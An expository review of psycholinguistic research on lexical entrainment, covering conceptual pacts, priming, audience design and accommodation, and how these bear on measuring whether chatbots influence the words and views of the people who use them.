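# Lexical entrainment between people and language models as a measure of influence

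## How conversation partners come to share words

Lexical entrainment is the tendency of conversation partners to settle on the same term for the same thing. One flatmate may say "sofa" and the other "couch", but after ten minutes of working out how to get it up the stairs, both will probably use the same word. People also do this with machines. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reported that people seem at least as ready to adopt a computer's terms as another person's.

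Chatbots have raised the question of whether shared words are a sign of influence. Suppose someone complains to a chatbot about a boss who checks everything, the chatbot's reply includes the word "micromanagement", and the person uses the word in their next message. The person may only be cooperating, reusing the word because it is convenient and sure to be understood. Or the chatbot may have influenced the person, meaning that it caused a change in what they say or think that outlasts the conversation. The message alone doesn't show which happened. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much sharing of words ordinary cooperation produces, and psychologists learned much of this by studying conversations between people, well before today's chatbots appeared.

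### The vocabulary problem

The words that conversation partners share need explaining because people often start with different names for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. Brennan reports their range for computer commands as 7% to 18%. To get rid of a file, someone might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash", and whichever of these a designer picks, most users would choose a different word.

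Letting the system accept synonyms only partly solves the problem. Even with 20 synonyms for a single command, the chance of a match reached only about 80%. Synonyms also create ambiguity. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command by it only 15% of the time. A count of shared words alone therefore doesn't show whether people mean the same things by them.

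People vary as much in the words they choose in conversation as they do when naming commands. In one experiment by Brennan and the psychologist Herbert Clark, people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same terms for a common object. But partners who refer to an object repeatedly within a conversation end up using the same terms for it. If they chose independently, they would match about as rarely as people in different conversations, so something during the conversation must narrow the choice.

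### Arranging pictures by talking

Much of the research on how conversation partners come to share words uses one task or a variant of it. Two people sit with a screen between them, each with the same set of picture cards. One, the director, has the cards laid out in a target order. The other, the matcher, has them jumbled and must rearrange them to match. Neither can see the other's cards, so they have to rely on words. The experimenters then shuffle the cards, and the pair repeats the task with the same pictures over several rounds. This lets researchers track what the pair calls each picture from the first round to the last.

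Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg devised the original version of the referential communication task. In 1964, Krauss and Weinheimer found that people shortened their descriptions of a figure as they referred to it repeatedly, but only if the listener could speak in return. Practice alone can't explain the shortening, because speakers who heard nothing back got just as much practice but no sign that they had been understood.

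Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how partners come to share words for figures that have no ready-made names. They used 12 tangrams, black silhouettes made by rearranging seven basic shapes. In each of eight pairs of Stanford students, one student, the director, described the figures to the other. The pairs went through the set six times in about 25 minutes. One director first said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating", except with two arms stuck out in front. In the second and third rounds the director still described a person ice skating and mentioned the arms, but from the fourth round on said only "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of turns they needed per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

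Some of this shortening may happen because fewer cards remain as a round goes on, so each takes less description to pick out. The twelfth card needs no more than "the last one". In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. But the cards run out at the same rate in every round, so this reduction should have stayed the same. Instead, it dropped to 1.0 words per position in the second round and 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took this to mean that pairs were by then relying on descriptions they had already agreed on, whatever other cards remained. Comparing word counts overstates the support for their view a little, because an 8-word description can't be shortened much. But as a share of the average description, the reduction per card also fell by about half, from roughly 11% to 5%.

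In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model, a pair reaches a shared description when the speaker presents a phrase and the listener accepts it, which has to happen before the two move on. Listeners often accept by saying "okay" or letting the talk continue. Otherwise, the speaker has to say more. One director tried "the rabbit", got a drawn-out "uh" in reply, and added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down; then the matcher said okay. Matchers asked for more in this way on 36% of placements in the first round. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher accepts at once, made up 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the sixth. Sometimes the matcher supplied the word. When a director got stuck on number 12, the matcher offered "chair", and the director accepted it with "With the chair, right."

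In this process, which psychologists call grounding, partners establish that something said has been understood and accepted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, give the example of a man who says "my dogs" to refer to his feet. He and his listener must both come to believe that he means his feet, and she has to give him some evidence that she understands. In the ice skater example, the listener might not have understood the bare phrase in the first round, but by the fourth the pair had grounded it.

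However, the roles in this experiment were fixed, with the director doing nearly all the naming and the matcher mostly agreeing. The results are therefore better evidence that pairs settle on a term than that both partners use it. Clear evidence that both use it requires a task in which both give descriptions.

### The maze game

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, used a computer game to study how conversation partners describe locations. Two players in separate rooms each saw a maze of boxes joined by paths and had to move a marker to a goal. Gates blocked some of the paths. A player could get the gates changed only if the partner stepped onto a certain box, and only the player who needed the change could see which box that was. So each player constantly had to find out where the other was and give directions. Garrod and Anderson collected 1,396 descriptions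 of locations from 56 games between pairs of Glasgow undergraduates.

The players described where they were in four main ways. They gave a route from a landmark ("go two along and two up"), gave a position on a line of boxes ("third box from the right"), treated the maze as a grid ("C 4"), or picked out a shape, such as a rectangle, and named one of its corners. Routes were the most common, at 37% of descriptions, and shapes were the least common, at 17%.

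A player's choice among these types of description depended heavily on the partner. Among the 20 pairs whose first and second games could be compared, 10 shared a main type in the first game and 19 did in the second. By chance, 28% or 29% of pairs would be expected to match. Partners also kept matching each other as their descriptions changed. Between the first game and the second, the number of players relying mainly on shapes fell from 9 to 2, while the number relying mainly on grid references rose from 4 to 11.

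The partners in each pair shared a whole scheme of description rather than just a word, and the scheme determined what their words meant. One pair would use "row" only for horizontal lines of boxes while another would use it only for vertical ones, and neither pair had trouble communicating.

Players could have agreed on terms, but Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games, usually late and after a good deal of trouble. Even then, the negotiated scheme predicted just 59% of the descriptions that followed. They proposed that players were following a rule that took much less effort, which they called output/input co-ordination. Each player phrases what they say using the same scheme they needed to understand the last relevant thing their partner said. If both partners do this, they will soon be using one scheme, and neither has to work out what the other knows or prefers.

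Garrod and Anderson inferred the rule from transcripts and did not test it experimentally against alternatives. Later researchers have proposed other mechanisms, including priming (a word just heard becomes easier to produce) and audience design (choosing words to suit a particular listener). But if the rule is even roughly right, people who follow it will routinely pick up a chatbot's terms without having changed their minds about anything.

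The transcripts also complicate the idea that influence would show up as one partner making all the changes. Under a strict version of the rule, once partners match, neither can improve the scheme without breaking the rule. Some pairs got around this by letting one player lead. In one game, a player first used "row" for horizontal lines. The partner began using it for vertical ones, and the first player went along. Then the partner switched to bare pairs of numbers, "three, three", and the first player answered "five, four". The pair's remaining 54 descriptions all followed that scheme. This asymmetric entrainment, in which one partner moves toward the other's words more than the reverse, arose between two students trying to get through a maze. Asymmetry in a chat log could arise in the same way.

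The rule also doesn't guarantee that partners who talk alike understand each other. Players assumed they shared a scheme as long as they could make sense of what they heard. But the centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" whichever corner a player counts from. Two players could both correctly call it "C 3" while counting from different corners, and not notice the difference until one of them named another box.

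### Counting shared words

Researchers need narrower terms than entrainment to measure how partners come to share words. One such term is uptake, a speaker's use of a word that the partner introduced. In one of Brennan's examples, a user asks what college Aida attends, and the system uses the word "school" in its answer. The user would show uptake by saying "school" in the next question.

Convergence is a measured rise in one speaker's use of a feature when the partner has used it. For example, if a person writes "we" in 10% of replies when the partner's last message lacked the word and in 14% when the message contained it, the person has converged on "we" by four percentage points. Nobody could tell which particular uses of "we" the partner caused.

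"We" is also a function word, meaning a grammatical word such as a pronoun, article or preposition ("she", "the", "of") rather than a noun or other content word. Function words are useful to count because they appear in conversations about any topic. But "the" isn't a name that two people could agree to give an object, so converging on function words differs from settling on a name like "the ice skater".

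A person and a chatbot can each take up the other's words. A large language model, the program behind the chatbot, writes a reply one word or piece of a word at a time, each time using all the text so far to calculate what is likely to come next. That text includes the user's messages, so words the user has typed can become more likely in the reply, without any lasting change to the model. If both sides say "micromanagement" in a transcript, one has to check who wrote it first before treating it as evidence that the person took up the chatbot's word.

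## Conceptual pacts: shared words as shared ways of seeing

Two people who use the same word for something may also have agreed on how to look at it. Brennan and Clark (1996) built a theory of lexical entrainment on this idea in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*. In their theory, a speaker who calls an object "the loafer" is proposing to treat it as a particular style of shoe. The listener can accept, change or refuse the proposal. If the two agree, they have made a conceptual pact, which is a temporary agreement between particular partners to view a thing in a certain way, marked by a shared term.

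*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which pairs matched cards showing tangrams. One director called a figure "a candle", but the matcher couldn't find anything like a candle, and going over the figure's geometry didn't help. The director then suggested someone in bell-bottoms doing a split in the air, and the matcher saw it. The pair took 16 turns to agree, but by the fourth round the figure was simply "the bell bottomed jumper".

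To ground that phrase, the two only had to establish which figure it referred to. According to the theory of conceptual pacts, they also came to see the figure in the same way, as a person rather than a candle.

### The principle of contrast

Inferring a shared view from a shared word assumes that no two words are exact synonyms. The linguist Eve Clark calls this the principle of contrast, meaning that any difference in form marks a difference in meaning. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, point out that a speaker could call the same object a dime, a coin, money or a metal object. "Money" brings to mind what the object can buy, and "metal object" brings to mind what it is made of. If the four terms were interchangeable, a speaker's choice among them would reveal nothing about how the speaker was thinking of the object. Agreeing on a term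 would still be useful, but it would not indicate a shared view.

The premise supports some inferences from shared words to shared ways of seeing better than others. "Sofa" and "couch" may differ in who says them and where, and that contrast is enough to satisfy the principle. But flatmates who settle on "sofa" have hardly come to see the furniture differently. Calling a boss's constant checking "thoroughness" rather than "micromanagement" makes much more difference to how one sees the boss.

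Even then, a pact applies only to the current conversation. Someone might go along with a chatbot's word "micromanagement" to get advice, while privately thinking that the boss has good reasons. The shared term is decent evidence of the view the two are working with, but weaker evidence of what the person believes.

### The loafer experiments

Brennan and Clark tested their theory in three experiments with a card-matching task. They varied the sets of cards to change how specific a speaker needed to be. In set A, the loafer was the only shoe, so "the shoe" was enough to identify it. Set B included other shoes, so speakers had to say something like "the loafer". In set C, the loafer was again the only shoe.

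In Experiment 1, speakers kept the over-specific term in set C 52% of the time, although a speaker who gave only as much information as the listener currently needed would have gone back to "the shoe". They kept it more often if they had used it more, 69% of the time after four trials with set B and 35% after one.

Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, consider this weak evidence that pacts last, because speakers often give more detail than they need to. That habit could account for some of the 52%, but it doesn't explain why the rate nearly doubled with more set B trials. Still, a word might come more easily just because the speaker has said it several times, without any agreement. Experiment 1 shows that the history of a conversation affects word choice, but leaves open whether that history amounts to a pact.

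In Experiment 2, different pairs rarely chose the same term for the same picture, so it is unlikely that each picture had one obvious specific name.

Experiment 3 comes closest to distinguishing a pact from a habit. Brennan and Clark compared what directors said to a familiar matcher with what they said to a new one, and found that directors dropped the over-specific term more often with the new matcher. The directors had practised the term in both cases, so practice can't explain the difference.

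### Two predictions about chatbots

The theory makes two predictions that researchers could test on conversations with chatbots. One is that a pact belongs to a particular partner. Suppose the person complaining about the boss picks up "micromanagement" from the chatbot. If they use the word only because of a pact with the chatbot, they should be less likely to use it when describing the same boss to a friend. If they use it just as often with the friend, there must be another reason. The word may have become easier to recall, or they may have decided that it fits the boss well.

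It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as the same partner when it begins a new conversation with no record of the last one. Some users may feel they are talking to a familiar partner, and others that they are starting afresh. Researchers would have to find out which before using a second chat as a test.

The other prediction is that once both partners have accepted a term, they share it, and it shouldn't matter who proposed it. A user should therefore reuse the chatbot's terms as readily as their own. This doesn't quite hold even among people. As Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen note in *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?* (2020), Knutsen and Le Bigot found that people are more likely to reuse expressions they produced themselves than ones their partners produced. One likely reason is that a speaker's own words are easier to remember.

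A chatbot user who favours their own terms isn't necessarily resisting the chatbot, since people do the same with each other. It would be more surprising if users reused the chatbot's terms more than their own, and a conceptual pact alone wouldn't explain that.

### Speakers who change partners

Stellmann and Brennan examined in more detail what happens to a term when a speaker changes partners. Two pairs in neighbouring rooms matched the same cards. One pair settled on "the bell bottomed jumper" for a figure that the other pair came to call "the anchor". After four rounds, the experimenters swapped partners between the rooms.

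The first director dropped the phrase that had just worked and told her new partner that the figure looked like "maybe a person jumping in the air" in bell-bottoms, or else a candle. She offered her description tentatively, as she would to someone who had never heard it. The new partner couldn't see it. Eventually the director suggested an anchor, which happened to be what the new partner had called the figure before, and they kept that. In the other room, the remaining two took 27 turns to arrive at "bell-bottom anchor".

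The original partners then reunited for four final rounds. Both pairs returned at once to their old terms, one to the bell-bottoms and the other to the anchor. Horton and Brennan report that pairs in the experiment often switched back this smoothly, and they argue that people must remember both the phrase they used for a figure and the partner they used it with.

This complicates any test of whether a word has outlasted a conversation. The first director stopped mentioning bell-bottoms once she and her new partner had settled on "anchor", but she hadn't forgotten the earlier description. Someone who stops using a chatbot's word with friends may likewise still remember it and use it in the next chat. Its return there may show only that the person has resumed an old pact, so the words they use with other people are better evidence of influence.

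### When a partner changes the term

If pacts are specific to particular partners, they should also affect what listeners expect. A listener who has agreed with someone on "the shiny cylinder" should be confused when that person switches to "the silver pipe". By the principle of contrast, a new term suggests a new meaning, so the listener may look for a different object. A newcomer who says "the silver pipe" should not cause this confusion, because they never agreed on another term with the listener.

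Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested this by tracking listeners' eyes. Each listener followed instructions from two assistants, who took turns in the room so that neither would seem to know the other's terms. One assistant established a term for an unusual object. Later, that assistant or the other referred to the object again, using the old term or a new one.

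Listeners found the object equally fast whoever used the old term. When they heard a new term, they took about 286 milliseconds longer and looked at more of the wrong objects first if it came from the person who had established the old term. They had no evident trouble with a new term from a new speaker. The experiment was small, with 24 listeners and eight objects, but the difference is what the theory predicts.

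Children seem to have similar expectations. In a study by Matthews and colleagues, described by Kronmüller and Barr, three- to five-year-olds were most confused when an adult changed a term that same adult had established. The children often protested aloud. However, they sometimes also protested when a new adult used a different term, even though that adult had never agreed to the original one.

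### Evidence that the partner doesn't matter

A year before Metzing and Brennan's paper, *Anchoring comprehension in linguistic precedents* (Barr and Keysar, 2002) concluded that listeners' expectations don't depend on the partner at all. In one experiment, a listener arranged objects on shelves with a live speaker and also heard recorded instructions over headphones, which the live speaker couldn't hear. The live speaker named some objects, and the recording named others. When the live speaker then used one of these names, listeners found the object about 1,500 milliseconds faster than if they had heard no name for it before. Their times differed by only 50 milliseconds depending on whether the name had come from the live speaker or the recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

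Another of their experiments used words that begin alike. A woman's voice repeatedly called one picture "the sportscar" and another "the carnation", because other cars and flowers were in view. Then the car and the carnation appeared without the others, and the listener heard "car". A listener who expected the specific terms should briefly mistake this for the start of "carnation" and look at the flower. Listeners did expect the specific terms, but they expected them just as much from a man who had supposedly just arrived as from the woman who had been using them.

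Both results fit a simpler explanation than a pact, which is that the listener has learned that a word goes with an object and applies this to any speaker. Metzing and Brennan's results for old terms agree with Barr and Keysar's. The two sides disagree about what happens when a speaker changes the term, which Barr and Keysar's shelf experiment didn't test.

### Weighing the two sides

Kronmüller and Barr pooled the data from ten eye-tracking experiments, including Metzing and Brennan's experiment and Barr and Keysar's shelf experiment, and found that the partner matters in two ways. Listeners looked at the right object slightly sooner when the person using an old term had established it, but this advantage was gone by about 700 milliseconds after the speaker began the phrase. When the speaker used a new term, listeners did better if the speaker was also new. This effect became reliable only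 at about 800 milliseconds, and then it lasted.

The first effect is so brief that it is easy to miss. Barr and Keysar measured only how long listeners took to settle their gaze on the object, and by then the advantage would have faded. When Kronmüller and Barr examined the same data moment by moment, they found a pattern like the one in the other experiments.

The largest effect, however, was that listeners did better with old terms than with new ones regardless of who was speaking. To estimate how much of this benefit depended on the speaker, Kronmüller and Barr compared the benefit when the original speaker used the term and when a different speaker did. Suppose an old term raises a listener's tendency to look at the right object by 31 points with the original speaker and by 9 points with a different one. The average benefit is 20 points, of which 9 occur with either speaker and 11, or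 55%, depend on who is speaking.

In the pooled data, an average of 55% of the effect depended on the partner, and this share ranged from 44% to 67% as listeners worked out what the speaker meant. Kronmüller and Barr conclude that partner-specific factors explain at most half of the total effect. Their own average is slightly above half, so it would be fairer to call the partner-specific and partner-independent parts about equal. Either way, a theory based only on pacts leaves much of listeners' behaviour unexplained.

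Pacts may not explain all of the partner-specific part either. Kronmüller and Barr suggest that a familiar voice helps the listener remember. They cite an experiment in which people identified someone from a name, such as "Kevin", more easily when a friend said it than when a stranger did. The advantage was no smaller when the friend was quoting somebody who didn't know Kevin. If listeners had been considering what the source of the message knew, quotation should have reduced the advantage.

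The slower effect looks more like reasoning about what the speaker knows. In an earlier experiment by Kronmüller and Barr, listeners had to remember a string of digits on half the trials. They began to make allowances for a new speaker's new term at around 900 milliseconds without the digits, but showed no sign of doing so until after 2,400 milliseconds with them. *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* (Kronmüller and Guerra, 2020) developed these findings into a two-stage account, with a quick stage in which the speaker serves as a cue to memory and a slower one in which the listener infers what the speaker means.

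Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner specific adaptation in dialog*, argue that listeners can allow for their partner early. They reanalysed Metzing and Brennan's data and found that listeners allowed for a new speaker between 600 and 900 milliseconds. They attributed the longer delays in Kronmüller and Barr's work to the use of recordings, since a listener can't ground a term with a recording. Kronmüller and Barr reply that even in the reanalysed data, an effect that didn't depend on the speaker came first, between 300 and 600 milliseconds. They add that Brown-Schmidt's experiments with live speakers mostly found no allowance for new speakers.

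An experiment by Shintel and Keysar suggests that listeners expect speakers to stick to their words even without an agreement. Some listeners watched a video of a speaker naming objects while the speaker was beside them, so both knew that the listener had heard the names. Others watched it alone and had no reason to think the speaker knew they had heard the names. When the speaker later changed a name, both groups slowed down by about the same amount.

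### How easily a pact gives way

Brennan and Clark described pacts as temporary, but their set C results might suggest that partners cling to them. Ibarra and Tanenhaus tested how readily people let a term go when their task changes. Nine pairs of students picked out oddly shaped puzzle pieces without knowing what the pieces were for. Then they learned that the pieces made an animal and began to build it. One pair had been calling a piece "the wrench", but once they were building a lion, they called it "the leg", and neither remarked on the change.

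Speakers were more likely to change an accepted name in the building phase than before it, and more likely to do so without preparing their partner. In all 16 cases where a pair renamed a piece as a body part and then found that it didn't fit there, they went back to the earlier name. They had kept both views of the piece available and used whichever suited what they were doing.

In a second experiment, 15 pairs slid tiles around a board to arrange pictures of animals, some clip art and some tangrams. A few tiles stayed covered until a player moved them. A pair might be calling a tangram "the camel" when a player uncovered a clip-art camel. Speakers added a distinguishing description to 19.6% of their references before such a discovery and to 53.2% afterwards, with phrases such as "the real camel" and "the origami camel". The number of times they had already used the plain name made no detectable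 difference.

Ibarra and Tanenhaus take this to mean that repeating a name doesn't make it resistant to change. But the experiment had only 15 pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect. Going from "the camel" to "the origami camel" is also a small change, since the speaker still sees a camel and has only added a detail to prevent confusion.

The result is also compatible with the 69% and 35% that Brennan and Clark found. In set C, "the loafer" still identified the right card but was more specific than necessary, whereas in the tile game "the camel" had become ambiguous. Repetition may make people more likely to keep a term when a simpler one would do, but have little effect once the term becomes ambiguous.

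The same could happen in a chat. A user might accept the chatbot's term "micromanagement" while working out what is wrong at the office, then write "frequent check-ins" in an email to the boss. The new task calls for a different description, so the switch doesn't show that the user has rejected the chatbot's view.

### Shared words without a pact

Bangerter and colleagues asked whether partners would still come to share words if they never discussed the same object twice. Some pairs did the usual matching task, with the same cards in every round. Others got new cards each round, so they could not form a pact about a card and reuse it. The researchers left out talk about where to put the cards so that it would not distort the comparison.

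The pairs with new cards still reused more of their words as the rounds went on, though less than the pairs with the same cards. But they adapted better to unfamiliar pictures or a new partner. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these pairs had developed a general way of describing the pictures. After calling one figure an ice skater, for instance, a pair might start looking for people in the others, rather than animals or geometric shapes.

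That is arguably still a shared way of seeing, but it applies to a whole kind of picture, and the partners may never have explicitly agreed on it. A user and a chatbot could similarly come to share a vocabulary during a long discussion of work without settling on a name for any particular thing.

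## Three explanations of why speakers reuse a partner's words

Partners who never form a pact still come to share words, so pacts can't be the only reason people reuse what they hear. Psychologists have proposed three other explanations. Suppose again that someone writes "micromanagement" just after a chatbot has used the word. The word may be fresh in their mind (priming). They may have chosen it because the chatbot's use of it suggests that it understands the word (audience design). Or they may want to seem agreeable or close to the chatbot (social accommodation). All three explanations fit that one message, but they lead to different predictions about when people will reuse a word and when they will stop.

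### Automatic priming

*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) proposes the interactive alignment model, a theory of conversation based on priming. To understand "sofa", a listener has to activate the word in memory, and the activation takes a while to fade. Pickering and Garrod assume that people use the same stored words and grammar for speaking and listening, so "sofa" has an advantage over "couch" when the listener next mentions the furniture. Saying "sofa" then activates the word again in the first speaker, which makes that speaker more likely to reuse it too. The model has no "decision box" in which the listener chooses whether to copy.

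Some of the best evidence comes from grammar, because people rarely choose a construction for their listener's sake. In an experiment by Branigan, Pickering and Cleland, two people took turns describing pictures, but one was secretly following a script. The other tended to reuse whichever construction the scripted speaker had just used, such as "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or "the cowboy offering ...". This happened even when the two descriptions had no content words in common, and the effect was stronger when they shared a verb.

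*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reports that participants questioned after experiments very rarely noticed matching their partner's phrasing, though they sometimes noticed matches related to meaning. This suggests an automatic process, as do children's mistakes. When Garrod and Clark gave the maze game to seven-year-olds, the children kept copying a partner's type of description even when it was causing misunderstandings. Older children and adults were twice as likely to try something new.

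Pickering and Garrod accept that speakers sometimes reason about what their listener knows, but argue that this takes effort, so people do it mainly when simpler ways of fixing a misunderstanding have failed. Brennan and Metzing objected in *Two steps forward, one step back* (2004) that the model leaves out evidence of flexible, partner-specific processing. Responding to critics in *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod continued to defend a minimal role for modelling the other person.

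### Audience design

In audience design, the speaker estimates what the listener will understand and chooses words accordingly. Branigan and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence a speaker can use. One is the listener's background. A resident of Edinburgh can say "the Scott Monument" to another resident, but might tell a visitor to look for a tall pointy monument. The other is the conversation so far. If the listener has called something a "chair", they must know the word, so it is a safe choice.

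This can lead people to adopt words they would not normally use. Bortfeld and Brennan found that native English speakers took up phrases from non-native partners who were having trouble understanding, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair. Native speakers can easily recall "rocking chair", so ease of recall is an unlikely explanation.

However, speakers can choose words that suit a listener without reasoning about that listener. In *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, Horton and Gerrig (2005) discuss a woman who tells a friend on the phone that "Jessica's going to help", without explaining who Jessica is. She must judge that her friend knows Jessica and will recognise her from the first name alone. Horton and Gerrig argue that ordinary memory can often supply such judgements, because talking to a friend brings to mind the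 people and events associated with that friend. Talking to a partner could likewise bring to mind a word the two have already used.

### Social accommodation

The psychologist Howard Giles began developing communication accommodation theory in the early 1970s, at first to explain why people change their accent or language depending on whom they are talking to. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) lists the desire for approval as an important motive. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants to be liked talks more like their partner. A speaker who wants to mark a difference, usually between their group and the partner's, talks less like the partner.

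Status affects which speaker adjusts to the other. Giles and Ogay cite a study of the American talk-show host Larry King, who shifted the pitch of his voice toward President Clinton's. Lower-status guests, such as Vice-President Dan Quayle, shifted toward King more than he shifted toward them.

The most distinctive evidence comes from speakers who move away from their partner's way of speaking. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe an experiment with people who were learning Welsh and valued their Welsh identity. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions, and at one point challenged their reasons for learning a "dying language with a dismal future". They answered this challenge in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral question. Some added Welsh words, and one woman fell silent and then gently conjugated a rude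 verb into the microphone. Priming should have drawn them toward the man's speech, and they are unlikely to have added Welsh words to help him understand.

In another study they describe, speakers of different status sounded alike at first and then diverged. Each shifted toward how they expected someone of the other's status to sound. Priming can't easily explain this either, since the speakers moved away from what they actually heard.

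Most of this evidence concerns accent, pitch and choice of language, so it supports the theory less directly for individual words. Branigan and colleagues mention a study in which waitresses received larger tips when they repeated orders exactly than when they paraphrased them. This shows that repeating words can be rewarded, but not that people usually do it for the reward. Branigan and colleagues also point to advocates who stick to "fetus" or "unborn child" whatever the other side says. These advocates may be distancing themselves from an opponent, but they are also rejecting the view that the opponent's word implies.

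### What the explanations predict

| | Priming | Audience design | Social accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | Reuse fades as other talk intervenes | Reuse lasts while the speaker remembers what the partner understands | Reuse lasts while the speaker wants approval or closeness |
| With a new partner | The word carries over | The speaker drops the word if the new partner may not know it | Reuse depends on how the speaker regards the new partner |
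| With a less competent partner | No increase, and perhaps a decrease | More reuse | No direct effect, though competence may affect status |
| Speaker's awareness | Usually none | The speaker may know the reason for the choice | Sometimes deliberate, sometimes not |

Some of these predictions are better tests than others. Suffill, Kutasi and colleagues (2021), in *Lexical alignment is affected by addressee but not speaker nativeness*, cite an experiment in which people were less likely to reuse a partner's name for a picture after eight intervening turns than after two. This fits priming, but it also fits audience design, because speakers who have forgotten a partner's word can't choose it for the partner's benefit. A drop in reuse with a new partner isn't decisive either if, as Horton and Gerrig suggest, the old partner's presence was helping the speaker remember the word. Varying the partner's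 competence separates priming from audience design more clearly, because only audience design predicts more reuse with a partner who may know fewer words.

### Native and non-native partners

Suffill and colleagues tested this prediction with 42 native and 36 non-native speakers of English. Each participant and a partner took turns directing each other around a city map to deliver objects. The partner worked for the experimenters and followed a script. Twelve of the objects had both a usual name and a less usual but acceptable one, such as "mug" and "cup". The partner used the less usual name for half of them. Some participants had a partner whose first language was English and others had one whose first language was Mandarin, but the script was the same.

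Participants used the less usual name 57% of the time after hearing it and 5% of the time after hearing the usual one. In an earlier test, people naming the pictures without a partner gave the less usual name first about 17% of the time. Participants also reused the less usual name more with a non-native partner. Rates back-calculated from the researchers' statistical model are roughly 50% with a native partner and 65% with a non-native one. Whether the participants were native speakers made no detectable difference.

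Suffill and colleagues argue that priming alone would have produced the opposite result. An unfamiliar accent takes effort to decode, which should leave less attention for the words and so activate them less. But someone who has to listen harder might remember a word better. Speakers might also reuse a partner's word out of politeness, since using a different name could seem like correcting the partner's English.

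The end of each round provides some evidence against the other two explanations, better memory and politeness. Participants then listed where the objects had gone, and it no longer mattered much whether the partner recognised a name. Better memory or politeness should have had the same effect in these lists as earlier in the round, but the researchers found no reliable difference between native and non-native partners. This favours audience design, but not conclusively. The analysis of the lists excluded ten participants, all non-native speakers, and didn't directly test whether the effect had shrunk. There were also only two partners of each kind, so something about those four women other than their accents may have affected the results.

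Bortfeld and Brennan had found no such difference. Native speakers came to share terms with non-native partners as often as with each other. But the pairs in their study talked freely, so the partners differed in many ways besides what they were likely to understand.

### When speakers don't copy each other

If priming is automatic, it should show up in everyday talk as well as in experiments. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for it in two collections of recorded British conversations, one with 6,616 turns and the other with 95,169. They compared each turn with the other speakers' preceding turns. To estimate how much would match by chance, they also compared people's turns with random ones from elsewhere in the collection.

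Once shared words were accounted for, people repeated the grammar of the turn they were answering less than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means no match and 1 means an exact repeat, the shortfall was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger. The match rose toward chance for turns further back, whereas priming should be strongest for the most recent turn and fade with distance.

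Healey and colleagues suggest that people have to respond to what was said, which often means using the same words differently. When one speaker mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary, the other replied "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeating the name but not the sentence around it. This divergence differs from that of the Welsh learners, because speakers can vary their grammar without wanting to distance themselves from their partner.

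The finding that people match less than chance applies only to grammar. People repeated words more often than chance would predict. In the larger collection, the match in words was 9%, about three percentage points above chance. Even that difference may overstate the effect of hearing a word, because the random turns came from other conversations, and two people discussing a phone will both say "phone" whether or not either is copying the other.

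However, an average over all words can hide strong entrainment on a few. Laboratory tasks concentrate on words that are alternatives to each other, such as "mug" and "cup", but most words in a conversation aren't like this. Results also depend on the measure. *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that speakers diverged in their function words in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which earlier researchers had found convergence using other measures.

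### Combining the explanations

Branigan and colleagues point out that the explanations don't exclude one another. Priming may make a word easier to produce while the speaker also has reasons to choose it. They expect deliberate choice to matter more when misunderstanding is likely, and more for words than for grammar, because words affect meaning more directly. Later work on the interactive alignment model gives speakers more control. In *Mechanisms of alignment*, Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2023) keep automatic activation but add that partners continually check whether they understand each other and signal the result with an "mhm" or a "huh?"

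This is probably closer to the truth, but it makes the theory harder to test. In *Lexical alignment in triadic communication*, Foltz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) had 40 pairs of German-speaking students place pictures on a grid. A voice over headphones told the student giving instructions which picture came next. Sometimes the voice used a different name for a picture than the partner had, such as "pitcher" instead of "jug". The students overwhelmingly used the voice's name, although they were talking to the partner.

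The students' use of the voice's word looks like priming, because that word was the most recent. But Foltz and colleagues note that the students may have treated the voice as an authority that knew the correct names. The students could also safely ignore their partner's word, because the pictures were too different to confuse. If they had kept the partner's word instead, audience design would have explained that choice. A theory that allows any mixture of the mechanisms can explain either result afterwards, unless its proponents specify in advance when each mechanism should dominate.

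Researchers can still test one of the mixed causes by changing one thing about the partner and keeping the words the same, as Suffill and colleagues did. The difference between 50% with native partners and 65% with non-native partners depends on who the partner is. The 50% is well above the 17% for people naming pictures with no partner, but researchers can't tell from this experiment how much of that increase comes from priming and how much from choice.

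### What this means for influence

Priming could lead someone to reuse a chatbot's word, such as "micromanagement", without knowing it, so asking users whether the chatbot had affected their wording would not reveal the effect. But influence has to outlast the conversation, so a word that comes more easily for only a few turns is not yet a sign of it. Priming would matter more if repeated exposure led to entrenchment, a lasting strengthening of the word in memory.

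If audience design explains reuse, the user chooses the word for this partner and may drop it when the chat ends. People would also reuse the most words from a chatbot they thought barely competent, because they would trust it least to understand other words. A high rate of reuse could then reflect a low opinion of the chatbot.

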